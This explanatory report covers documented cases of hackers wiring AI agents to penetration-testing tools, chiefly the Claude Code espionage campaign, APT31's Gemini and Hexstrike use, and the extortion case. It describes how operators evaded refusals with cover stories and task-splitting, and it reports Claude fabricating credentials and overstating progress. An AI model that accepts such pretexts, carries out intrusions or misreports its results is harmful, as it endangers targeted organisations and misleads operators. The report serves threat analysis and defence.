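# State-linked and criminal hackers who connect AI agents to attack tools: the documented cases

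## How an AI agent is connected to attack tools, and the stages of an intrusion

Since late 2025, security firms, AI companies and governments have described network intrusions in which hackers gave an AI agent access to attack tools and let it do some or all of the work. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with software tools, so that it can act, read the result and choose the next step. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first large case, in which a group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by November 2026 both state-linked groups and criminal gangs were adopting frameworks that run several agents at once. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers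 ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an intrusion that Google's analysts believe ran from start to finish without a human. Hackers set the goal in all of these cases. In the incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), no attacker directed the models. Claude models broke into three real organisations during tests, and OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, also during tests.

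### From advice to action

A chatbot takes in text and gives back text. A hacker who asks one about a flaw in a router may get a helpful answer, but still has to read it, try something, see what happens and ask the next question. Much of the misuse on record is of this sort. The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, found that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

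Turning a chatbot into an agent takes fairly little software. A program sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model outputs text that names a tool and the input for it. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which selects the next step. This repeats until the model reports success or someone stops it. Because the model produces only text, the program carries out every action that involves another computer.

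PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program analyzed by Google Threat Intelligence Group, is close to the simplest form of such a loop. It sends one of Google's Gemini models a description of what is on the phone's screen, receives an instruction to tap or swipe at a specific spot, and carries it out.

Hackers have automated their work with scripts for decades. IBM's *What is Model Context Protocol (MCP)?* attributes the difference an AI model makes to judgement, because the model selects the tool and adapts to the result. An ordinary script fails when a server responds in a way its writer did not foresee, whereas an agent can read the error and try something else. The agent can also misread the error. Anthropic found that in the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes made up login details or reported public information as secret. When an agent works in a loop, its next step builds on such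 false results.

### What a framework and MCP add

An attack framework is software that connects a language model to hacking or security-testing tools and coordinates their work. A single loop works poorly for a long job because a language model can take in only so much text at once, and a scan of a company's network may produce far more than that. So the framework splits the goal into tasks and gives each to a sub-agent, a separate run of the model with a narrow assignment. It also keeps a memory outside the model, a record of what the agents have found and tried, so that a later run can continue the work.

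Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a suspected China-linked actor ran a framework called Hexstrike with a memory system that kept a continuously updated map of the targets' exposed systems. The agent switched between tools based on its own reasoning. The actor also used Strix, which has several agents look for weaknesses and confirm them.

The tools still need a way to exchange requests and results with the model. Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard that lets a language model call outside tools. Before there was a standard, a developer had to write a separate connection for each pairing of model and tool. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* explains that with MCP, the developer builds the connection once and any compatible AI can use it. The protocol's documentation compares it to a USB-C port. MCP is a general-purpose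 technology that can connect a model to a password cracker as easily as to a calendar, so one can infer little about the people behind a case from their use of it.

The tools connected to the agent also have legitimate uses. Penetration testers, who are authorised to break into a system to find its weaknesses, have to do what an intruder would do: scan the network, guess passwords and try known flaws. Unlike intruders, they have the owner's permission, but no software can detect that by examining the target. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, the operators of the Claude Code campaign gave their agent open-source penetration-testing tools such as network scanners and password crackers. They also told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm, which was plausible because security firms do give models that work.

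Agent frameworks, too, are used by both testers and attackers. ARTEX, an open testing framework that runs several agents, became public in July 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Test d'intrusion* (2026). By the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising companies on how to withstand intruders who used it. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, adds that such frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs because they chain the separate steps of an intrusion together. A tester with a small team gets the same benefit, so banning the tools would also hurt defenders.

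### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, sorted by stage of intrusion. MITRE distinguishes fifteen tactics, from first research to deliberate damage. Seven stages are enough to follow the cases:

1. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the target, such as which machines face the internet and what software they run.
2. Initial access is the moment of getting into the network, whether through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceptive e-mail.
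3. The attacker then secures a foothold, a way to come back later, for instance by creating an extra account.
4. Privilege escalation means gaining higher permissions, at best those of an administrator.
5. Lateral movement takes the attacker from the first compromised machine to others in the same network.
6. During collection, the attacker finds and gathers the data worth having.
7. Exfiltration is copying that data out of the victim's network.

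Real intrusions skip stages and repeat them, and an attacker often collects passwords several times along the way. When a report gives a number of targets, it matters which stage the attacker reached in each, because the number may include organisations the attacker failed to break into. The Claude Code operators tried to get into about thirty organisations and, by Anthropic's account, succeeded in a small number of cases.

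Two techniques are common around initial access. Remote code execution (RCE) means making someone else's computer run the attacker's instructions over a network. A flaw that permits RCE can give the attacker a foothold almost at once if the machine faces the internet, or help with lateral movement if it is an internal server. SQL injection targets the database behind a website. Programs query databases in SQL, and a badly written site can treat a visitor's input as part of a query. The attacker may then reach the data without going through the stages in between. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that intruders used SQL injection to get into a Thai government system and then took employee data. Agents do not need novel methods to get into systems with ordinary faults, since they can use old techniques such as SQL injection, which Anthropic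 lists among the basic and well-known ones.

The word "firewall" can mean two things, and it is not always clear which one a report refers to. A web application firewall (WAF) is a filter in front of a website that blocks requests that look like attacks. A firewall appliance is a device at the edge of a network that controls which connections can pass in or out. An attacker who bypasses a WAF has got a request through to the website, but the website may not have a flaw to exploit. Taking over a firewall appliance is usually more serious, because the attacker then controls a machine that carries the organisation's traffic.

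### Four degrees of autonomy

The stage an intrusion reached shows how far it went, but not whether a human or the AI was directing it. In a June 2026 analysis, Anthropic noted that the Claude Code operators received its maximum risk score of 100, although they used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors. The code and tooling around the model set them apart, because it let an agent link the stages by itself. Even a complete list of their techniques would not have shown this difference. To compare the cases by autonomy, this report uses a scale of four degrees.

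| Degree | What the model does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Answers questions, writes code or text | Everything that touches the target |
| Execution directed step by step | Runs tools against the target | Decide on each next step |
| Execution with human approval at a few points | Plans and carries out long stretches of the work | Choose the target and approve the decisive steps |
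| Unattended operation | Carries the intrusion through from start to finish | Build the system and start it |

AI can help hackers do great harm even when it has little autonomy. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals with a zero-day, a software flaw that is exploited before the software's maker knows of it or has fixed it. Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the code to exploit it. They planned to use the code on a large scale themselves, so the model's role counts only as advice on the scale of autonomy, but that advice may well have been more dangerous than many clumsy agents.

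In the "vibe hacking" operations that Anthropic reported in the summer of 2025, a model did hands-on work under step-by-step direction from people. The espionage campaign later that year belongs one row further down the table. Anthropic estimates that the AI performed 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. The number of decisions is more informative than the share of work, because an agent could do nearly all of the work while a person made every decision that mattered. In one such decision, recorded by MITRE, the operators reviewed a summary of the collected data and approved it before exfiltration.

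The reference case for unattended operation is the one Google published in November 2026. Its analysts named the system "exploit_agent". It looked for weaknesses in widely used software, wrote attacks on them and launched the attacks automatically. The intrusion ran unattended, but people still prepared the system. Otto mentions a configuration file with instructions on where to enter the access keys for the AI services, so somebody set the system up and either paid for the access or stole it.

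Anthropic and Google each presented their case as a first, a year apart. The claims are compatible, because Anthropic described an attack without "substantial human intervention" and Google described one with no human in the loop at all. Google's stronger claim is harder to establish, because a logged approval proves that a person took part, while the absence of one is weaker evidence that nobody was watching.

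### Who the attackers are, and why they have so many names

State-sponsored hackers are those whom a government directs or pays. "State-linked" is a weaker term for groups that evidence connects to a government without showing that it gave the orders. Criminal hackers work for money. Investigators infer which kind they are dealing with from the victims, the tools and infrastructure, and traces such as the language of comments in the code, but they cannot always identify the group or government responsible. The comments in exploit_agent were in Russian, and the victims were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google concluded that the hackers spoke Russian but named neither a group nor a state. That seems right, because a country's intelligence officers and criminals speak the same language, as do many people abroad.

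Careful sources also differ in how confidently they attribute the same case. Anthropic assesses "with high confidence" that the group behind the Claude Code campaign was Chinese and state-sponsored, while MITRE's entry on the campaign makes the weaker claim of a "likely China nexus". Governments tend to be slower than companies to attribute attacks. According to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer security team, Austria summoned the Russian ambassador on 14 July 2026 over an attack on its foreign ministry in 2019 and 2020, after the European Union had formally attributed it to the Russia-linked group Turla. For most of the agent cases, then, the only attribution available so far is a company's judgement.

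Hacking groups have several names because each security company applies its own label to a cluster of intrusions that share tools, servers or habits, and companies with different customers see partly different sets of intrusions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) states that exact matches between companies' labels are rarely possible for this reason. Google still introduced new names, because two of the group's predecessor teams had kept separate lists. The second word of each new name gives the category: CASTLE for Chinese groups, RELIC for Russian, ION for Iranian, NEPTUNE for North Korean and COMET for criminal gangs. The Chinese group APT31, for example, became TIDE CASTLE. When a group might fit several categories, Google picks the one it considers most important for defenders, so the name may not show that the group has mixed motives.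 Clusters at an early stage of investigation keep the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized", and a number.

A single hacking group can have more than a dozen names. Google used to call the Russian group Sandworm "APT44" and now calls it "SANDWORM RELIC". SecurityWeek lists thirteen other names for it, including Seashell Blizzard and Voodoo Bear.

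## APT31 and the Hexstrike toolkit: testing for remote code execution and firewall bypass

The US government has also linked APT31 to the Chinese state. On 25 March 2024 the Department of Justice released an indictment of seven hackers associated with the group, which it described as working in support of China's Ministry of State Security. The Treasury announced sanctions the same day. HarfangLab's *Analysis of the APT31 indictment* (2024) points out that the US government seldom discloses how it reaches its attributions, which makes them hard to check, but that none had so far proved wrong. APT31 has also spied on Russia, which China treats as a partner. According to The Record's *China's APT31 linked to hacks on Russian tech firms*, the Russian security company Positive Technologies found that the group had spent years inside Russian technology companies and quietly copied their data.

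In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had observed APT31 using Gemini in the last quarter of 2025 to study specific targets in the United States. The hackers told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert and gave it a made-up reason for their questions. In one case they posed as a security researcher trying out the MCP tooling of Hexstrike, a public attack framework. They had Gemini analyse remote code execution, ways around a web application firewall and the results of SQL injection tests, and used it to draw up testing plans for the targets.

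Remote code execution and firewall bypass are related because a flaw in a website is of little use to an attacker if the filter in front of the site blocks the attack. "Firewall" here means that filter, not a firewall appliance.

A contracted security tester might send Gemini much the same requests, and Google concedes that the activity blurs the line between a routine security assessment and malicious reconnaissance. These requests differed in who sent them. Google says the groups it caught made mistakes in hiding their operations, but it does not explain how it tied the accounts to APT31, so Google is the only source for that link.

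### What Hexstrike is

Hexstrike is a free, open-source framework by the security researcher Muhammad Osama. It appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 10 July 2025, according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, months before APT31 tried it. Osama says it lets models such as Claude and GPT run more than 150 security tools by themselves. Its stated uses are penetration testing, security research and "bug bounties", the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws to them.

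Most of the tools are older than Hexstrike and work without it. Hexstrike connects them to the model and retries when one fails. About 6,200 GitHub users had bookmarked the project by January 2026, and about 10,900 by August.

Criminals took an interest in Hexstrike within weeks. On 26 August 2025, the software company Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, a device that manages traffic at the edge of company networks. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) describes forum posts from the next 12 hours in which people discussed using Hexstrike to find and attack vulnerable devices. The writer of one post, in Russian, claimed to have succeeded. Others offered to sell lists of apparently vulnerable devices.

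This is evidence of interest, and perhaps of scanning. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that cybercriminals had used the framework to exploit the flaws, but a boast on a forum cannot establish that. Break-ins at NetScaler customers in those weeks do not show that Hexstrike was used either, because attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws when Citrix disclosed it. The claim that the framework cuts the work from days to under ten minutes comes from the attackers. Elsewhere in the same article, Check Point Research writes only that an operator can *initiate* the task in that time, which is much easier than completing it.

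The Hexstrike project replied on LinkedIn that it had built the framework "to empower defenders, red teams, and researchers" (red teams are testers who play the attacker). There is no reason to doubt this, but anyone can download the framework.

Debatty (2026), in *Experimenting with AI driven pentesting*, tried Hexstrike on a machine equipped for penetration testing and called the results "inconclusive". Only 73 tools were available on the machine. Some failed because Hexstrike gave them wrong instructions, and in other cases it scanned systems unrelated to the test. The set-up timed out on anything larger than a toy website. The last change to the code that Debatty found was almost a year old. This was one person's trial, and a well-staffed state group might have had fewer problems. Still, it is a reason not to infer that APT31 had a working autonomous hacker from the fact that it tried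 Hexstrike. The group does seem to have been trying out the toolkit, so its cover story may have been partly true.

By then Hexstrike was also part of a criminal product called Xanthorox. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and used MCP to connect them to Hexstrike and other open-source software. Its sellers had advertised it as a custom-built, self-hosted AI that could write malware and ransomware by itself, but the investigation found no custom model. Google shut down the accounts involved.

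### Analysis and planning, with no reported break-in

Google describes only reconnaissance and preparation for initial access. It does not report that APT31 got into any of the American targets, nor does it name them or say how many there were. The existence of SQL injection results suggests that someone had already sent test requests to the targets' websites. It is not known who ran those tests or whether they found a usable flaw.

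Google did not report what came of APT31's testing, though it did report what followed in other cases from the same months. An unattributed actor, UNC6418, used Gemini to look for e-mail addresses and soon afterwards attacked those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* describes a Chinese group that researched people in Pakistan and later included similar targets in a campaign. Google therefore probably knew of no intrusion by APT31, but it could easily have missed one, because it sees what people ask Gemini and much less of what happens in the networks of American companies.

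It is also unclear how closely Gemini and Hexstrike were connected. If the hackers ran the tests themselves and asked Gemini what the results meant, the model only advised them, but if Gemini called Hexstrike's tools through MCP, the case counts as execution directed step by step. Google also hints that the hackers may have invented their scenarios to get Gemini to write prompts for penetration tests. Advice is the safest classification on the published evidence, because people chose the targets, made up the story and decided what to ask, and nothing published suggests that the model moved from one stage of an intrusion to the next without them.

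This fits Google's overall judgement in February that it had not seen any state-backed group achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". A group can work much faster without achieving that. In the same report, Google called language models essential tools for state-backed groups in technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages.

The judgement also covers only what Google could observe. In February, Google wrote that it had found a tool advertised for building autonomous agents but no evidence that attackers were using such capabilities, although Anthropic had described the Claude Code espionage campaign three months earlier. Each company sees the misuse of its own models best, so Google could learn little from APT31's conversations with Gemini about what the group may have been doing with other models at the time.

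### Bans, updates and the refusals that UNC795 met

Google disabled the accounts and other assets linked to the activity. It reports that the state-backed groups' requests triggered Gemini's safety responses, but does not say how much help APT31 had received by then. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used the cases to update the model and its classifiers, which screen for signs of misuse, so that Gemini would refuse to give this kind of help in future.

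In a short statement on the February findings, Google (2026) said the purpose of the bans was disruption. Little more can be expected from them, since Hexstrike also works with models from other companies. The May 2026 edition of the threat tracker shows how some groups prepare for losing accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one China-linked actor, UNC6201, attempting to automate the registration of premium AI accounts, and another, UNC5673, pooling accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Attackers also continued to give models a false expert role. A group called UNC2814 had recently told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while the group looked for flaws in routers and other devices. Google does not report whether the updated model complied.

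UNC795, a China-based actor, used Gemini several days a week and at every stage of its attacks, to fix code, do research and produce technical capabilities for intrusions. Its activity triggered Google's safety systems, and Gemini did not comply with attempts to create what Google calls "policy-violating capabilities".

UNC795 also used Gemini to create a tool that would use AI to audit code, that is, search software for flaws. Google took this as a likely sign of interest in agents. It reports the tool separately from the refusals and does not mention that Gemini declined to help with it. If Gemini did not refuse, that would be unsurprising, because software companies audit code every day and a request for such a tool does not look like an attack. A refusal depends on the model, or a classifier, recognising harm in the conversation, and APT31's cover story exploited the same weakness. A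 ban can also draw on what Google knows about the account holder, which matters more when attackers ask for ordinary security work.

### Hexstrike with a memory, and Strix

By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was writing that in some attacks the language model was "no longer merely a passive advisor but an active participant" that could make tactical decisions. Its main example was the suspected China-linked actor that had combined Hexstrike with a memory system and also used Strix. The actor targeted a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform.

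The attribution is weaker than in the APT31 case. Google suspects a link to China but does not name the actor or connect it to APT31. It also does not identify the model that operated the tools. The May findings come from Gemini, Google's own research and investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business, but Google does not say which of these uncovered this case.

Strix, like Hexstrike, is open source and meant for testers. According to the University of Nebraska at Omaha, it was released in August 2025 and uses separate agents to map exposed systems, test for a particular type of flaw such as SQL injection, check the findings, and write the report. The agents work in parallel, and according to Help Net Security's *Strix*, when one discovers something, others change course to follow it up. The project's page carries a warning to test only applications that the user owns or has permission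 to test.

A memory outside the model keeps the agent from examining the same machines twice, and no one has to keep notes and feed them back in. The memory system in this case was a temporal knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, along with when each fact was true. It might record that a server ran a certain program in March and that someone had replaced the program by April. The agent can then use everything found so far to choose its next tool.

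A record also preserves mistakes, such as a flaw that a tool wrongly reported, and automated checking addresses this problem. Conventional scanners produce long lists of possible flaws, many of them false alarms, which take a skilled person a long time to sort. Strix tries to confirm each suspected flaw with a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw works. This is its advertised advantage over tools that only analyse code. The result is a shorter and more reliable list of flaws, which a company can use to fix its own website and an intruder can use to break in.

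Checking a flaw in this way on someone else's system usually means exploiting it, if only briefly. An actor who used Strix as its makers intended may therefore have moved from reconnaissance into initial access. Google does not report that this happened. It places the case under research and reconnaissance, refers to "discovery activities" and gives no outcome for either target.

The two additions take over note-keeping and sorting results, which used to need a person throughout. Somebody still had to pick the two companies and start the tools, and presumably decide what to do with a confirmed flaw. Google concludes that the combination "suggests" a move towards frameworks that can search for weaknesses with minimal human oversight. That caution is appropriate, since Google published no count of human decisions like the one Anthropic gave for the espionage campaign it reported. If the agent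 worked as described, it ranks a step or two above APT31's use of Gemini on the scale of autonomy, at least for reconnaissance.

The May report also covers APT45, a group associated with North Korea, which sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Google considers that volume impractical without AI. Some actors tested agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which Google interpreted as an interest in making attacks more reliable before using them.

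None of this proves that state groups as a whole had advanced between February and May, because Google was describing different actors and may have had different kinds of evidence about them. But in May, Google no longer made its broad statement about state-backed hackers. It used the phrase "breakthrough capabilities" only to say that propaganda campaigns and attempts to defeat the security of leading AI models had not achieved them. The same report described the criminals' AI-developed zero-day. By 18 November, Google had also published its case of an unattended intrusion, and *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) had reported that widely available AI tools were helping hackers breach corporate networks within hours.

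## The Claude Code espionage campaign against about 30 organisations

Shortly before APT31 questioned Gemini, another group had an AI model carry out break-ins itself. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it traced the activity, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. Anthropic believes the group is Chinese and state-sponsored, and calls it GTG-1002, a label of its own. Its September 2026 misuse report covers more than thirty other such labels.

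Anthropic published the case on 13 November 2025 and answered questions about it in Congress a month later. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is the transcript of that hearing. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies how its models could be misused, testified that an automated detection system had set off the human investigation within two weeks of the first attack that Anthropic could confirm. When a congressman asked why it had taken so long, Graham replied that the group had put great effort and resources into getting around the safeguards.

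The hackers targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that as many as four of the attacks succeeded and that the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic has not named the victims but writes that they included technology corporations and government agencies. It told the newspaper that the US government was not among the victims but would not comment on whether the hackers had tried to breach it.

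Some accounts exaggerated the campaign. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported breaches at 30 or more organisations, but that was the number of targets. At the hearing, some members of Congress spoke of an attack on the United States. Graham's written testimony mentions foreign governments and global companies, and some of the companies may be American. Two US senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), asked the National Cyber Director whether the group had targeted American agencies or contractors, so Congress did not know.

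### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a precursor in which a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

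Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped during the break-ins and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic writes that some were higher. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code made "both tactical and strategic decisions" in this "vibe hacking" case, including which data to take. In November, it described the same case as still directed by people. How autonomous the company makes a case sound depends a good deal on what it is comparing the case with.

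The main difference was the software around the model. The extortionist worked with Claude Code directly and gave it a file of standing instructions, while GTG-1002 built a framework that assigned the tasks. Yet the extortion case may have harmed more organisations, since GTG-1002 broke into four at most.

### Claude Code as coordinator

In GTG-1002's framework, Claude Code coordinated sub-agents that also ran on Claude. It gave them small jobs, such as scanning a system, checking whether a stolen login worked or extracting data from a database. MCP servers connected the sub-agents to a web browser, programs that analyse code and computers set up for penetration testing. Most of the attack tools were open-source testing software, of which Anthropic names the types but not the specific products.

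Ordinary software that people had prepared did part of the coordinating. It tracked each attack's progress, moved the work from one phase to the next and combined results from sessions that stretched over several days. This software therefore did some of the work that Anthropic credits to the AI when it writes that the AI ran most of the campaign.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building this framework was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work. Once the framework existed, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

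Claude is trained to refuse such work. To get around this, the operators used their cover story about security testing and split the attacks into tasks that looked harmless individually.

### The six phases

People did most of the work in the first phase. They chose the organisations, entered them into the framework and presented the cover story.

In the second phase, Claude carried out reconnaissance on several targets at once, keeping the information on each separate. For each target, it listed the systems it could reach, studied how users logged in and noted possible weaknesses. In one of the successful break-ins, it also mapped the victim's internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. The operators did not guide the individual steps, but according to Klein, a person reviewed Claude's findings before it went on to test the systems.

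In the third phase, Claude looked for flaws it could use, wrote code to exploit them and tested the code against the target. It then wrote a report, and an operator decided whether to use the flaws to get in and stay in. Claude ran its test before the operator approved anything, and as with Strix, the test may already amount to a brief intrusion. In an example Anthropic gives, Claude's part of this sequence took one to four hours and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

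In the fourth phase, which covered lateral movement and some privilege escalation, Claude collected login details inside the network, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. The operators reviewed the stolen logins and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. Otherwise, Claude chose which systems to move to next.

According to Anthropic, Claude had the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, it searched databases, extracted data, identified proprietary information and sorted it by its intelligence value. In Anthropic's example of this phase, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. During those hours, Claude also created an extra user account so that the hackers could return.

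A person approved the final selection of data to exfiltrate, but the data may already have been stolen by then. In the example, Claude downloads the complete results to a "local system" before the operator reviews anything. If that system was inside the victim's network, as MITRE interprets it, the operator could still prevent the theft. If it belonged to the hackers, the operator was only choosing which stolen data to keep. Anthropic's summary mentions decisions about the "scope and retention" of the data, which fits either reading.

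The sixth phase, documentation, ran throughout the campaign. Claude kept files on the systems it had found, the logins, the stolen data and the progress of each attack, without being asked each time. These records let one operator take over from another. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer-term spying. If so, banning the accounts ended Claude's part in the campaign but left intruders in the victims' networks, and only the victims could remove them.

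The most successful intrusions went through all seven stages, from reconnaissance to exfiltration.

### What the 80 to 90 percent counts

Anthropic has defined its best-known figure in several ways. According to the full report, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work", while people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". According to the shorter announcement, the AI performed 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the figure was the share of tasks that Claude automated, and also that it was the share of work that people used to have to do. These shares can be very different, because scanning a company's entire network and approving the theft of its customer records could each count as one task.

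Anthropic says it based its estimate that people did 10 to 20 percent of the work on the pace of the activity, the number of requests and the patterns of use. It has not published the calculation. In the two examples that give times, the operator accounts for roughly 1 to 14 percent of the total time, depending on which ends of the time ranges one uses. That is mostly below Anthropic's figure, so the company probably either measured something other than time or included human work that the examples leave out.

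The figure appears to exclude the weeks or months spent on the framework, since it describes only the operation. It also does not measure success. Hours that Claude spent on organisations it never got into raise its share of the work as much as hours spent on successful break-ins, and it never got into most of the targets.

Klein and Graham both estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of a team of ten, though Graham called the number preliminary. If it is right, it is more useful than an estimate of how much of the work was automated, because the labour saved matters more to a spy agency.

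Anthropic's figure of "perhaps 4-6" human decisions is per "hacking campaign". This seems to mean the attack on a single target, because Anthropic writes elsewhere that Claude kept separate records for "each active campaign". On that reading, thirty complete attacks would have required 120 to 180 decisions. The real number was probably much lower, since most of the attacks failed, some presumably early.

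The full report names three decisions that people made: whether to go from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen logins to move through the network, and what data to take. People also intervened in less formal ways. In one example Klein gave The Wall Street Journal, an operator told Claude that something did not look right and asked whether it was sure. It is hard to know whether Anthropic counted this kind of supervision as a decision point.

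Anthropic also corrected a claim about speed. It first announced that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then a day later changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". No person could type that fast, but simple scanning scripts have worked faster for decades, so speed alone does not show that a model was choosing the steps. Anthropic's better evidence is that large amounts of data went into Claude and comparatively little text came out. A hacker who wanted explanations would have produced the opposite pattern.

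### Results that Claude invented

Claude made up login details and frequently overstated its progress. In Klein's example, it reported that it had gained access to an internal system when it had not. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed to have achieved, and Graham testified that this took time and made the operation less effective.

The need to check Claude's results is hard to reconcile with reviews that took a few minutes. An operator can approve a plan in five minutes, but can hardly test a long list of stolen passwords in that time. Perhaps the checking took longer than in Anthropic's examples, or the operators missed some errors and found them later. Anthropic has not published how often Claude was wrong, which would help settle the question. It called the invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but Google reported a fully automated attack a year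 later.

False results also create a problem for investigators. Anthropic saw the campaign mainly through the attackers' use of Claude, and counting the successes Claude reported would give too high a total. The company says it "validated" the handful of successful intrusions but does not explain how. The obvious way would have been to ask the victims, whom it was contacting anyway. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyse the investigation's data, which was sensible given the quantity but makes the validation more important.

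### The evidence for a Chinese state group

The November report says that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored but does not explain why. Klein and Graham later gave some of the reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, Chinese time, took lunch breaks and weekends off, and appear to have stopped for a Chinese public holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

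The hackers' office hours suggest that they were salaried employees, but private companies in China keep the same hours, and a careful impostor could imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure is stronger evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can examine it. China denies involvement. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the subject to slander China. The foreign ministry said that Anthropic had provided no evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

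Several experts found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner could watch them. Graham's simple explanation was that the group chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. China-linked UNC5673, which pooled accounts for American models, seems to have made the same choice. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the group wanted Anthropic to catch it, as a message to Washington about what China's hackers could do. Little evidence supports this, and the group tried hard to hide.

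### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers quickly criticised the report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other victims recognise the same attacker. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it offered defenders nothing they could act on. The Stack quotes a specialist known as djnn, who complained that hardly any of the information was verifiable and asked which tools the hackers had used, what they had taken and who was at risk. Anthropic did not answer reporters' requests for technical details, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

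Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators, but not publicly. The recipients were technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with the company, and Graham testified that they included rival AI developers. This may well have protected those partners, but it does not help a chemical manufacturer without such an agreement or let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

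In *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, the market research firm Forrester makes the best argument in Anthropic's favour, that only AI vendors can see enough of how attackers use their models. A victim's records may show a scan, a login and a large download, but they do not show whether a person, a script or a language model was responsible. Publishing the hackers' internet addresses would have helped victims find the intrusion but would have done almost nothing to confirm Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

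Outsiders can sometimes detect a model's involvement, though. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded that a China-linked group was using language models for phishing and malware, partly because of the pace of the campaigns and the nonsensical decisions in them. Volexity had to infer this from the attacks and could not say how much of the work the models had done, but it published its indicators. Anthropic could measure autonomy better, but it could still have published more about the intrusions.

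Anthropic also had a stake in the story. Its report ends by advising security teams to use AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence, and Graham used the case before Congress to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He had a stake too, since Meta was known for releasing open models.

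None of this shows that the account is false. Much of the account is embarrassing to Anthropic, whose safeguards had failed and whose product kept producing fabricated results. Graham also repeated the main points under oath, and a company would be unlikely to let an employee do that with an invented story. But the hearing produced no independent confirmation. The other witnesses, from Google, a quantum security company and an investment firm, seem to have known about the case only from Anthropic's report.

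Critics are right that the techniques were old, and Anthropic's Graham told Congress that the campaign used no fundamentally new methods. Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether this matters. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that many researchers compare AI to Metasploit, a useful, decades-old hacking toolkit that, in their view, did not make attacks worse. Anthropic argues that if ordinary tools suffice, groups with less skill and money could soon run similar campaigns.

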